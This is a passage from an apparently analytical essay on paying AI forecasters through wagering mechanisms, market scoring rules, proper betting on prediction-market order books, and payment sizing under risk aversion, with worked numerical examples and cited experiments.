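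Chen, Devanur and colleagues showed in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that such a range exists whenever the other forecasters disagree. B may believe 0.6, or it may know nothing about the drug and have guessed that some rivals would report less than 0.6 and others more. Arbitrage gives a forecaster with its own view no reason to misreport, because honest reports still earn the most on average. But it rewards operators that have no view, at the expense of those that do. Operators without a view need a good guess at the other reports, which they could get by putting the question to the commercial models their rivals probably use.

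A no-arbitrage rule can compare each forecaster's score with the score of the others' average report, instead of with the average of their scores. B's rivals report 0.6 on average, the same as B, so B neither gains nor loses. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, A gains $1.33 or loses $2.67, and C loses $1.60 or gains $2.40. The sponsor keeps the remaining 27 cents in either case.

This change costs the forecasters a little money. It also lets a forecaster profit when a rival's report improves. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 50% likely, while one rival stakes $1 on 100% and another stakes $2 on 0%. The rivals' stake-weighted average is 33%. If the $1 rival corrects its report to 50%, the average falls to 17%, because its error had been partly cancelling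 out the other rival's. The new average is further from what the forecaster believes, so the forecaster's expected payout rises. For most sponsors, this should matter less than paying operators that know nothing.

In this literature, "arbitrage" can also mean a sure gain for a group that coordinates its reports, which can be possible even when no single forecaster can secure one. If a sponsor pays two forecasters separately by Brier score, and they believe 0.8 and 0.6, they can both report 0.7 and earn 2 cents more in total whatever happens. In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) found payment rules that prevent this while still rewarding honest reports.

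### Bets left on the table

After the weighted-score rule has set the payouts in the example, A and C would still like to bet more. A would buy ten contracts on approval from C at 65 cents each. A thinks they are worth 80 cents and C thinks they are worth 50, so each expects to gain $1.50, and both have enough unused stake to cover the bet. *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, by Freeman and Pennock, cites a proof that no wagering mechanism can guarantee honesty, voluntary participation and no loss for the sponsor while also leaving no bets that the forecasters would still like to make with one another.

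Freeman and Pennock argue that real betting systems usually sacrifice honesty for more trade, because people come to trade and a system with little trade attracts nobody. They study a form of parimutuel betting, the system used at racetracks, in which the losers' money goes to the winners. The rule sets the price at which bets on the two sides balance. Suppose three forecasters stake $1 each and believe that an event has probability 0.4, 0.667 and 0.8, respectively. If all report honestly, the price is 66.7 cents and the middle forecaster expects to gain nothing. If the middle forecaster reports 0.6 instead, the price falls to 60 cents and it expects to gain 5.6 cents. In simulations with forecasts from a real contest, Freeman and Pennock found that chances to profit from a false report were rare and mostly disappeared as the number of bettors grew. A sponsor with three AI forecasters has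 too few bettors to rely on this result.

Chen, Liu and Wang avoid the impossibility result by using a lottery. Each forecaster gets tickets in proportion to the money it would have received under the ordinary rule, and one winner takes the whole pool. After an approval, A would have received $11.35 including its stake, so it now has a 28% chance of winning $40. Its average payout is the same, so honest forecasts still earn the most for an operator that cares only about averages. No bets are left to make, because every forecaster risks its whole stake. There is also no arbitrage in the formal sense, since B can now lose its $10. But B still gains 15 cents *on average* in either case, so the lottery still rewards it for forecasting between the others. A made the best forecast, yet it has a 72% chance of losing its whole stake. That much luck makes the lottery a poor fit for a sponsor that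 wants to learn which forecasters are good.

A second random design scores each forecaster against a copy of the outcome that the mechanism sometimes flips, then corrects the score so that it is right on average. The same correction can also account for errors in the official result, provided the sponsor knows how often they occur.

### Making the stake match the expected advantage

A sponsor may want to use stakes as weights when it combines the forecasts, so that a forecaster with special knowledge of a question has more influence on it. The weighted-score rule works badly for this because the best stake is usually all or nothing. If *w* is a forecaster's stake and *V* is the total that the others stake, the rule is equivalent to:

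payout = [*wV* / (*w* + *V*)] × (own score − others' average score)

If the others stake $30 in total, the multiplier in square brackets is 7.5 for a stake of $10, 12 for $20 and 15 for $30. It keeps growing as the stake rises, but more slowly. A forecaster that expects to beat the others should therefore stake as much as the rules allow, whether it expects to beat them by 0.01 or by 0.2. One that expects to do worse should stake nothing. The sponsor learns which forecasters expect to win, but not by how much. Lambert and colleagues note, however, that an intermediate stake can be best when the amount others stake carries information about the outcome.

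In July 2026, Luo and colleagues proposed a family of mechanisms for language models, called WALLA, that changes the rule in two ways. The benchmark *b* now depends only on the other forecasters, and each forecaster pays a charge that grows with the square of its stake:

payout = *w* × (*s* − *b*) − *cw*²

Here *s* is the forecaster's own score and *c* is a constant that the sponsor chooses. Let *A* be the advantage the forecaster expects, meaning the average of *s* − *b* according to its own belief. Its expected payout is *wA* − *cw*². Raising the stake by a dollar adds *A* to the expected gain and about 2*cw* to the charge. The forecaster should therefore raise its stake until the two are equal:

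*A* = 2*cw*, so *w* = *A* / 2*c*

If *A* is zero or negative, the best stake is zero. A forecaster that expects twice the advantage should stake twice as much. For example, suppose *c* is 0.005 and a forecaster expects to beat the benchmark by 0.1.

| Stake | Expected gain before the charge | Charge | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.50 | $0.125 | $0.375 |
| **$10** | **$1.00** | **$0.50** | **$0.50** |
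| $15 | $1.50 | $1.125 | $0.375 |
| $20 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0 |

The new benchmark also fixes a weakness in the older honesty result. Under the weighted-score rule, a forecaster's score affects its payout more when others stake more. If others tend to stake more when one particular outcome occurs, the forecaster should shift its report towards that outcome. Lambert and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster with no information should report 49.4% instead of 50%, and show that the bias shrinks as the number of forecasters grows. In WALLA, other forecasters' stakes do not affect how much a forecaster's own score counts, so the bias disappears.

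In return, the sponsor may have to pay. When scores run from 0 to 1, it can lose at most 1/(4*c*) on a question, however many forecasters take part. If *c* is 0.005, that limit is $50. The sponsor loses the full $50 when one forecaster stakes $100 and scores 1, while rivals with tiny stakes score 0. The winner earns $100 minus a $50 charge, and the rivals lose almost nothing. Doubling *c* halves the sponsor's maximum loss, but it halves everyone's best stake too. The sponsor can also make a profit, since it keeps the charges.

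WALLA has two versions. WALLA I uses the average of the other forecasters' scores as its benchmark, which allows arbitrage. WALLA II uses the score of the other forecasters' average report, which prevents arbitrage but lets a forecaster gain from a rival's improvement. In the drug example, the charge makes arbitrage nearly worthless even in WALLA I. B's guaranteed advantage of 0.02 justifies a stake of only $2, for a profit of 2 cents.

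Splitting a stake across several accounts is a more serious problem, and protection against it is not among the properties that Luo and colleagues study. Because the charge depends on the square of the stake, the total charge on two $5 accounts is half that on one $10 account. If rivals of the forecaster in the table have staked $30, its expected earnings under WALLA I are 50 cents with one account and about 61 cents with two, even though each account now raises the other's benchmark. Adding more accounts would reduce the charge further, almost to zero with enough of them. To prevent this, the sponsor would have to verify who runs each forecaster and allow one account per operator.

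### What the WALLA experiments found

Luo and colleagues tested the idea on four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine. They left the models' predictions unchanged and gave each model a small additional network to set its stake. This network took as input the model's internal state after it had processed a question, and learned from the payouts. The researchers then weighted the predictions by stake, combined them, and compared the results with equal weighting and with a centrally trained system that had access to the internal states of all the models. An operator would rarely give a sponsor or its rivals such access.

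| Percentage of questions right | Equal weights | Best single model | WALLA I | Centrally trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research questions, with the relevant abstract shown to one of four copies of a model | 71.7 | 87.6 (the copy with the abstract) | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Medical entrance exams | 76.5 | 79.8 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.2 | 87.2 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| School science | 87.4 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |

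WALLA beat equal weights on every test and came close to matching the centrally trained system. The gain was largest when one copy had information that the others lacked, because its network learned to stake more when it did. The benefit was smaller when the models differed only in general ability. On general knowledge and school science, using the best model alone would have done slightly better. WALLA II produced similar results.

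In a harder test, four different models answered the biomedical questions, one with the relevant abstract and another with an irrelevant one. WALLA I answered 81.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 74.6% for equal weights and 84.4% for the centrally trained system.

The forecasting test used invented events, each with a starting probability of 10% or 90%. One copy of a model also saw a warning signal that moved the correct answer closer to 50%, so the best-informed copy was the least confident. With four copies, weighting predictions by confidence always gave the informed copy the least weight, and the combined forecasts were off by 44 percentage points on average. The average error was 33 points with equal weights and 8.7 with WALLA I. This is good evidence that a learned stake can carry information that confidence alone does not.

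WALLA I did worse in the same test when the group was larger. With 12 copies, the informed one still always staked the most, but WALLA I's average error rose to 24 points, while the centrally trained system's rose only from 6.5 to 7.9. This is most likely because the 11 uninformed copies kept making small bets, which together outweighed much of what the informed copy knew.

The models also seem to have staked too much. On general knowledge, all four lost money on average, between 3% and 14% of what they staked, although for two of them the loss could be due to chance. In theory, a forecaster with no advantage should stake nothing and lose nothing. The training method probably explains the difference. After each question, it trained the network toward the stake that would have been best in hindsight, which is positive after a win and zero after a loss. Suppose a model beats the benchmark by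 0.3 half the time and trails it by 0.3 the other half. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should not bet. But its hindsight stakes average half of what an advantage of 0.3 would justify, and the network learns to bet that amount. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method encourages models to keep participating. Operators spending their own money would want a different method or would stop participating.

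The models' predictions were fixed, so the experiments did not test whether the payments keep forecasters honest. The method also requires access to a model's internal state, which an operator that rents a commercial model does not have. Luo and colleagues suggest that such models might learn from past payouts shown in the prompt, but they have not tested this.

### When to choose wagering over a market

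Wagering works well when a sponsor has a few known forecasters and few others would trade on the question. With only three participants, a market may have no trades, but a wagering mechanism still gives the sponsor three probabilities. The sponsor can discard an outlier, give more weight to forecasters with good records, or treat wide disagreement as a warning.

This method also suits decisions that a computer has to make quickly. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* gives the example of an online advertising exchange where companies bet on whether a visitor will respond to an advertisement. The exchange has milliseconds to choose an advertisement, which is too little time for a market to settle on a price. Honest reporting is also easier to automate than a trading strategy.

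A market works better than a wagering mechanism when news arrives over several months, because traders can act on it immediately. A wagering mechanism collects one report per round, so the sponsor would have to run new rounds as the news changed. A market also lets traders learn from the price, which helps when each knows a different part of the answer. On a busy public exchange, casual traders' losses fund the winnings, whereas a sponsor that invites a few skilled AI forecasters may have to add money itself.

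Lambert and colleagues describe two ways for a sponsor to add money. The sponsor can put a fixed sum into the pool, but this also rewards poor forecasts. If it added $4 in the drug example, C would gain 35 cents after an approval, despite having the worst score. Or the sponsor can enter a forecast and a stake of its own. Suppose C is the sponsor and stakes $20 on a report of 0.5 because it has no information. If the true chance of approval is 80%, the sponsor pays A and B a total of 70 cents on average. If the true chance is 50%, A and B have told the sponsor nothing useful, and it earns 50 cents on average from their mistakes.

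For a first scheme, a sponsor should probably use the weighted-score rule, enter its own forecast in this way, and assign every forecaster the same stake. The rule rewards honest forecasts even when forecasters don't choose their own stakes, and the sponsor can base its weights on their past scores. WALLA is worth trying when forecasters have private information that varies from question to question and the sponsor can check that no operator has more than one account.

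## Paying by trading profit in a prediction market

A sponsor can also pay forecasters by letting them keep their trading profits, which costs the sponsor nothing on a public exchange. Whether profit measures accuracy depends on how the market sets prices. Under a market scoring rule, a forecaster's profit equals the improvement it makes to the market's score. On an order book, profit also depends on how the forecaster sizes its bets and on who else is trading.

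### A market that pays for better scores

An automated market maker that uses Robin Hanson's market scoring rule always offers to trade and raises the price as people buy. The logarithmic version, LMSR, keeps count of the contracts it has sold: *y* contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, and *n* that pay $1 if it does not. A cost function converts these counts into dollars:

*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

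A trader pays the amount by which its purchase raises *C*. The price of the next "yes" contract is e^(*y*/*b*) divided by the sum in brackets. The sponsor chooses *b*, and the larger it is, the more contracts traders must buy to move the price by the same amount.

Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded, so the price is 50 cents. A forecaster that believes the event is 70% likely can buy 84.7 "yes" contracts for $51.10, which raises the price to 70 cents. If the event happens, the contracts pay $84.70 and the forecaster gains $33.60. Otherwise it loses the $51.10. The table shows what it would earn by stopping at other prices.

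| Price after the trade | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it does not | Expected gain at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | $18.20 | −$22.30 | $6.10 |
| **70 cents** | **$33.60** | **−$51.10** | **$8.20** |
| 80 cents | $47.00 | −$91.60 | $5.40 |
| 90 cents | $58.80 | −$160.90 | −$7.10 |

The forecaster does best by moving the price to the probability it believes. Its profit is *b* times the change in the logarithm of the market's probability for the actual outcome. That logarithm is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so the LMSR pays each trader for improving on the previous trader's score.

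A second forecaster, who believes the probability is 60%, then moves the price back down to 60 cents. It loses $15.40 if the event happens and gains $28.80 if it does not, an expected gain of $2.30. Together, the two forecasters gain $18.20 if the event happens or lose $22.30 if it does not, the same as one forecaster who moved the price straight from 50 cents to 60. The sponsor therefore pays only for the difference between the starting price and the final one. The most it can lose is *b* × ln 2, or $69.30, however many forecasters trade. An operator gains nothing by splitting its trade among several accounts, because moving the price in two steps costs the same as moving it in one. A forecaster that plans to trade again is less certain to be honest, since it may profit from misleading the others first.

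The large exchanges don't use this design. Gu and colleagues explain that funding every market in advance is impractical when there are thousands of them, and that US derivatives rules are written for order books. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later switched to an order book. These objections matter less to a sponsor with 20 questions, who would lose at most $1,386 in total at *b* = 100.

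### How order books break the link

On an order book, a forecaster can often buy ten contracts or a hundred at nearly the same price, so its belief determines which side to take but not how much to buy. Gu and colleagues show that an inaccurate forecaster can then make money and an accurate one can lose money.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 60%, a "yes" contract costs 50 cents, and a forecaster estimates the probability at 90%. The forecaster is off by 30 points and the price by only 10, but the forecaster still earns an average of 10 cents on each "yes" contract it buys at that price, because the true probability is above 50%. In the LMSR market above, the forecaster would have lost an average of $29.10 by moving the price to 90 cents.

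For the opposite case, Gu and colleagues use an event with three possible outcomes.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 10 cents | 89 cents | 1 cent |
| Forecast | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| True probability | 5% | 10% | 85% |

The market and the forecaster are both badly wrong, but the forecaster's squared errors have a smaller sum (1.12 against 1.33). If the forecaster bets only where it disagrees most with the market, it buys A for 10 cents, although A is worth 5 cents. It disagreed almost as strongly about B, and a bet against B would have earned 79 cents per contract on average.

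On a single yes-or-no question, a forecaster whose forecast is closer to the truth than the price will not lose money on average, because its forecast is always on the right side of the price. Over several questions, a forecaster can beat the prices on overall accuracy and still lose money. Suppose six contracts cost 50 cents each. For five of them, the forecaster gives 52% and the true probability is 40%. For the sixth, it gives 90%, which is exactly right. Its forecasts are much better than the prices overall, but if it buys one contract on each question, it loses an average of 10 cents on each of the first five and gains an average of 40 cents on the last, for an expected total loss of 10 cents.

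### Betting in proportion to the disagreement

Gu and colleagues solve this problem with what they call *proper betting*. Every proper scoring rule has a matching rule for sizing bets. For the Brier score, the forecaster buys contracts in proportion to the gap between its forecast and the price. In the six-question example, the gap is 2 points on five questions and 40 points on the sixth, so a forecaster that buys one contract on each of the five should buy 20 on the sixth. It then makes $7.50 on average instead of losing 10 cents.

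To see why this works, let *p* be the forecast, *q* the price and *x* the outcome (1 or 0). A forecaster that buys 2(*p* − *q*) "yes" contracts, or the equivalent number of "no" contracts when *p* is below *q*, makes:

profit = [(*q* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)²] + (*p* − *q*)² − liquidity loss

The part in square brackets is the *score gap*, the amount by which the forecaster's Brier score beats the market's. The next term is the *divergence*, which grows with the disagreement between the forecaster and the market. The *liquidity loss* is the extra money the forecaster pays because its own order pushes the price up.

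In the executive-order bet, Gemini 3 put "yes" at 31% and could buy "no" for 37 cents, equivalent to a "yes" price of 63 cents. Under the formula, it buys 0.64 "no" contracts, which made 40.3 cents when the President signed no order. Of that profit, 30.1 cents came from the score gap and 10.2 cents from the divergence.

The divergence is never negative. As long as it exceeds the liquidity loss, a forecaster more accurate than the price can expect a profit. Gu and colleagues also prove that no other betting rule guarantees this, apart from trivial variations. The guarantee is only that the average profit is positive, so another rule might earn more.

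The divergence also explains how the forecaster that said 90% made money. It would buy 0.8 contracts and earn 8 cents on average, the sum of a score gap of minus 8 cents and a divergence of 16 cents. In an LMSR market, the matching bet's liquidity loss equals its divergence, so profit equals the score gap and therefore measures accuracy. On a busy order book, the liquidity loss is small, so the forecaster keeps most of the divergence as a reward for disagreeing with the price in the right direction.

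### Proper betting on archived forecasts

Gu and colleagues tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI forecasters, some of which were the same model with different prompts. They compared each forecast with the Kalshi or Polymarket prices at the time and calculated what various betting rules would have earned. The table shows results for seven of the forecasters under the Brier version of proper betting, as percentages of the money spent.

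| Forecaster | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| Qwen 3.5+ (prompt B) | −58.4 | +64.0 | +5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 |

Five of the 18 forecasters were more accurate than the market, and all five made at least 25%. Five of the 13 less accurate forecasters also made money, although chance could explain the profit for all of them except GPT-5.5. A sponsor that hired every profitable forecaster would therefore have hired all five that were more accurate than the market and five that were less accurate.

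The betting rule made a large difference even for the five accurate forecasters. Equal bets on every contract would have returned 2% to 9%. Betting on the largest disagreement within each event would have lost 9% to 33% for four of the five. Full Kelly betting, which is designed to maximize long-run growth, would have wiped out four of the five accounts.

In a more controlled test, Gu and colleagues built four artificial forecasters with the same Brier score on the same 27,516 markets. The forecasters differed only in how far their forecasts strayed from the price and how often their larger disagreements were right. Under the Brier rule, they returned between 38% and 49% when all four beat the market by the same margin, and lost between 30% and 77% when all four trailed it by the same margin. So equally accurate forecasters can earn very different profits, especially when they are worse than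 the market.

The returns on archived forecasts are probably too high, because Gu and colleagues assumed that no bet would move the price. One simulated bet was on whether Dallas would get more than two inches of rain in January 2026. A "no" contract cost 5 cents, but Gemini 3 had estimated a 78% chance of "no" after reading the weather records. The bet returned 1,900%. A real trader might have found only a handful of contracts on sale at 5 cents, and would have paid much more for the rest of a large order.

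### A month of live trading

The $200 Kalshi account tested whether proper betting could work despite fees and missing counterparties. It ended the 26 days with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. Kalshi filled 236 of the agent's 396 orders, and the account never fell more than 16% below its previous high. The executive-order and petroleum-reserve contracts together produced 40% of the profit, so the result depends on few independent successes.

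Every two hours, the agent adjusted each position to match the current gap between its forecast and the market price. Gu and colleagues show that this strategy profits from predicting the next price, whether or not the forecaster is right about the event. An agent that buys a contract at 37 cents and sells it at 67 keeps the 30-cent gain even if the contract later pays nothing. A sponsor that pays by trading profit would therefore partly pay for forecasts of what other traders will do. It can avoid this by requiring forecasters to hold their contracts until settlement, but that ties up their capital for longer.

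### Accounts that lost money

Most of the other evidence is less encouraging, but it comes from older models. The largest live test is Prediction Arena, which Zhang and colleagues ran for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each of six models received current prices, its balance and a record of its recent wins and losses. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade in 29 series of Kalshi markets. The software blocked each model from putting more than 15% of its account into one market. From 9 February, the models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves.

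| Model | Settled Kalshi positions that made money | Return on Kalshi | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 51.9% | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.0% | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8% | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15.4% | −30.8% | 0.0% (no trades) |

Zhang and colleagues did not compare the models' probabilities with the market's, so their results cannot separate the effects of bad forecasts from those of bad trading. They conclude that accuracy was the main cause of success. The two models that won least often did lose the most, but GLM-4.7 had the smallest loss despite winning less than a third of its settled positions. Winning often is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a trader that buys only 95-cent contracts will usually win and can still lose money.

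The accounts were also less diversified than they looked. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were on the weather. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February, but five days later it lost 9% in a few hours when several related positions lost money at once.

The average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%, but the models traded there for half as long and made far fewer trades, so the smaller loss does not show that they forecast better. Even the model with the best record, Grok 4.20, lost money despite winning 71% of its settled positions.

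Trading costs reduce every active forecaster's profit. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives Kalshi's fee for an immediate trade as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. With that fee and a 4-cent gap centered on 50 cents, a forecaster can expect to profit from a trade only if it estimates the probability to be above 53.7% or below 46.3%.

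Arora and Malpani replayed four recorded Kalshi events to compare three traders. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and old model, lost 2.8%. A program that traded at random lost 0.1%, mainly because it traded so little. It lost about 6 cents per contract, compared with the model's 5 cents. The third trader followed a fixed rule, buying when a price fell well below its recent average and selling when it rose well above. It made no forecast of the outcome and gained 1.7%, nearly all of it on one Bitcoin event. Four events are too few to show that the rule works, but they show how a trader can profit without giving the sponsor any information about the question.

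Other benchmarks recorded probabilities and simulated the bets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which gave 23 models the same news and prices for 1,367 Kalshi events that settled before 11 October 2025. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the market's 0.187, but its simulated bets returned only 94 cents per dollar. Among the five models the paper highlights, Grok 4 ranked second on Brier score but fourth on returns, with 86 cents per dollar.

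The betting rule probably caused much of the loss. Prophet Arena put $1 on every contract, even when the model agreed with the price. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues applied the same rule to the market's own probabilities, which give no reason to bet on either side, and got back 90 cents per dollar. GPT-5 lost about half as much, although the margins of error overlap. PolyBench, a benchmark by Cheng, Liu and Long, includes order-book data. *Beyond Forecasting* reports that most models in it also lost money under realistic trading conditions, even when they were confident in their forecasts.

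All these models are now out of date. The archived forecasts by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a better guide to recent systems, and both were more accurate than the market. FutureSearch's gain over the summer is a more recent live-money result than Prediction Arena's.

Profit also depends on how good the other traders are. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* calculates what poll-based election forecasts would have earned against Kalshi's prices. All of them would have lost money on the presidential contracts, which drew more than $200 million. The one model that clearly beat Kalshi did so in House districts, where the contracts were six days old and had drawn very little money. A sponsor that compares forecasters by profit should therefore have them trade the same contracts at the same times.

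### Training a model to be right

Training a model to predict better can make it a worse trader. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, found this in a simulation of Bitcoin trading. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict whether the next day's market would rise, fall or stay roughly level, with a reward of 1 for the right category and 0 for a wrong one. Training made its predictions more accurate but lowered its trading return compared with the untrained model. *Beyond Forecasting* reports that the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

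Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which did not depend on the size of price movements. A model that correctly predicts nine daily rises of 1% and then misses a fall of 15% is right 90% of the time, but an investor who followed it would lose about 7%.

The result shows a risk in rewarding correct categories, more than a risk in rewarding accurate probabilities. The model had no reason to report how confident it was, and a Bitcoin position, unlike a prediction-market contract, has no fixed payout. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting closer to a forecasting scheme, in which a 14-billion-parameter model was trained on the outcomes of real events. The model matched the accuracy of much larger models and outperformed them in hypothetical prediction-market bets.

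### Choosing what to pay for

A sponsor that wants probabilities should pay for the score. If a market price exists, it can pay for the score gap:

payment = (*q* − *x*)² − (*r* − *x*)²

Here *r* is the forecaster's report and *q* is the market price at that time. The forecaster cannot change *q*, so an honest report still earns the most on average. A forecaster that copies the price earns nothing. One that disagrees with the price by only 2 points has a reason to report the difference, even though trading costs would have kept it from trading. The payment can be negative, so the forecaster has a stake. However, the sponsor has to fund the payments itself.

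Paying by trading profit makes sense when outside traders can fund the winnings and the sponsor mainly wants to attract capable operators. The sponsor should still require a probability for every question, including those on which the forecaster doesn't trade. Otherwise, the sponsor can't tell whether a loss came from the forecasts or from how the forecaster bet on them.

A third option is for the AI system to supply only the probability and for a fixed program to do the trading. *Beyond Forecasting* applied five trading rules to the same archived forecasts and got returns ranging from −55.5% to +15.9%, so the choice of rule can matter more than any likely improvement in the forecasts. It also notes that the models in Prediction Arena often did not follow the advice about risk in their prompts, while the limits built into the software held.

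Evidence from cryptocurrency trading also favours fixed rules. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed thousands of live AI agents between February and August 2026. About 43% of the positions they analysed were up by at least 3% at some point in the first day, but the agents closed nearly half of those at a loss. A fixed rule for when to sell would have added 0.39% per position. Barton and colleagues also gave leading models the same 416 trading situations and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions.

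However, the sponsor must not pay the forecaster the profit that the fixed program makes. Suppose the program follows the Brier version of proper betting, the price is 50 cents and the forecaster believes 70%. If the forecaster reports 70% honestly, the program buys 0.4 contracts, for an expected profit of 8 cents. If it reports 100%, the program buys one contract, for an expected profit of 20 cents. Exaggerating increases the forecaster's expected pay because a more extreme report makes the bet larger without raising the price per contract.

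Subtracting the divergence, (*r* − *q*)², from the forecaster's share removes this incentive. The honest report then earns 4 cents on average, and the exaggerated one loses 5. The remaining payment equals the score gap, so the sponsor can pay that directly and keep the trading account, including its gains and losses. If no busy exchange covers the question, an LMSR market among the invited forecasters makes the same deduction automatically, because the price rises as a forecaster buys.

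## Setting the size of the stake

Raising every payment gives the operator a stronger motive to do research but also makes its income less predictable. An operator that dislikes this uncertainty can reduce it by reporting a forecast that differs from its belief.

### How caution changes a report

Economists often model caution with logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of wealth is worth the same to the operator. Suppose such an operator has $10 and believes an event is 80% likely, and the sponsor pays by the Brier formula, multiplied by 100. An honest report of 0.8 earns $96 if the event happens and $36 if it does not. A report of 0.7 earns $91 or $51. The operator prefers to report 0.7, because it earns only $1 less on average ($83 instead of $84) and pays $15 more if the event does not happen.

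The operator picks the report *r* that gives the highest average utility:

0.8 × ln(110 − 100(1 − *r*)²) + 0.2 × ln(110 − 100*r*²)

The answer is about 0.70, so a sponsor that accepted the report as stated would have an estimate 10 points too low. The operator can adjust the language model's answers afterwards with one line of code, so it doesn't need to get the model to shade them.

The size of the distortion depends on how large the payments are relative to the operator's wealth. The table keeps wealth at $10 and belief at 0.8. Its last column shows how much an honest forecaster would gain on average from research that moves its estimate from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2.

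| Largest possible payment | Best report | Average gain from research |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.79 | $0.09 |
| $10 | 0.75 | $0.90 |
| $100 | 0.70 | $9 |
| $1,000 | 0.70 | $90 |

The best report stops falling once the payments are much larger than the operator's $10, because then only the ratio between the good and bad payments matters. An entry charge adds to the distortion unless the operator cares only about its average payoff. An operator with logarithmic utility, $100 and payments of up to $100 would report 0.75 if entry were free and 0.72 if it cost $75.

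In 1970, Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy showed for particular utility functions that risk-averse forecasters report probabilities close to even odds, while risk-seeking ones report probabilities that are too extreme (described in Carvalho, 2015, *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*).

### Ways to reduce the distortion

The simplest remedy is to keep payments small. If the largest payment is a tenth of the operator's wealth, a logarithmic operator with a belief of 0.8 misreports by only about one point. The drawback is that the nine cents in the table won't pay for much research. A sponsor can partly avoid this by spreading its budget over many questions. A hundred unrelated questions at $1 each reward a generally better system as much as one question at $100, while keeping each report close to honest. But they don't reward research that helps with only one question, and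 a hundred questions about the same election would behave more like one large question.

A second remedy is to pay in lottery tickets. The sponsor fixes a prize of, say, $100 and uses the Brier payment as the probability of winning it. If the operator believes an event has a probability of 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives it an 84% chance of winning, while reporting 0.7 gives it 83%. Because the operator receives either $100 or nothing, it cannot accept a lower average income in return for less variation. It therefore does best by maximising its chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk.

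This works only if the operator judges the scheme by its overall chance of winning, and if the prize is worth the same to it whether or not the event happens. The draw also adds luck. A forecaster that reported 0.8 for an event that did not happen still has a 36% chance of the full prize, so the sponsor should judge skill from the scores and ignore who won. A cautious operator may also ask for a higher average payment to accept the lottery.

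A third option is for the sponsor to let the operator shade its reports and then correct for the shading. The sponsor can ask for reports on events with known odds, such as a random draw with an 80% chance of success, under the same payment rule. If the operator reports 0.70 for those draws, the sponsor reads its other reports of 0.70 as 0.80. The correction fails if the operator's finances change. Once the operator has $1,000, it has little reason to shade, and the sponsor would misread an honest 0.70 as 0.80. A language model may also repeat the stated odds of the draw, which would reveal nothing about how it or its operator reports on questions with unknown odds.

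### Operators that already have money on the event

An operator's other assets can distort its reports even when the sponsor's use of the forecast doesn't affect those assets. Suppose an operator with logarithmic utility thinks a regulator has a 0.8 probability of approving a drug, and the operator's other wealth depends on the decision. The table shows the operator's best report under small and large Brier payments.

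| Other wealth if approved | Other wealth if not | Best report, payments up to $1 | Best report, payments up to $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 | $125 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| $200 | $50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| $50 | $200 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The operator uses the forecast as insurance. If a rejection would leave it poor, an extra dollar is worth more to it after a rejection, so it lowers its report to earn more in that case. Small payments, which work well against ordinary caution, make this problem worse, because a $1 payment leaves nearly all of the difference in wealth while a large payment makes up some of it.

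Lottery tickets don't solve the problem either. With a $100 prize, the operator in the second row would report about 0.60. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) showed that an expert's other stakes in the event can affect the stated probability under lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. *Eliciting beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2013) combined theory with an experiment on scoring rules and found complex distortions when payments grew, when people had a financial stake in the event, and when they could hedge their prediction with another bet.

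The honesty result still holds if the operator's other wealth does not depend on the event, or if the operator is rich enough that the exposure barely matters to it. A sponsor should therefore ask operators about their positions before asking for their forecasts. This matters especially for AI forecasters, because a company that sells forecasts may already be trading contracts on the same events on Kalshi. Hedging also affects market prices, since an airline may buy contracts on a rise in fuel prices to insure itself against a rise it considers unlikely.

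### The Kelly bet

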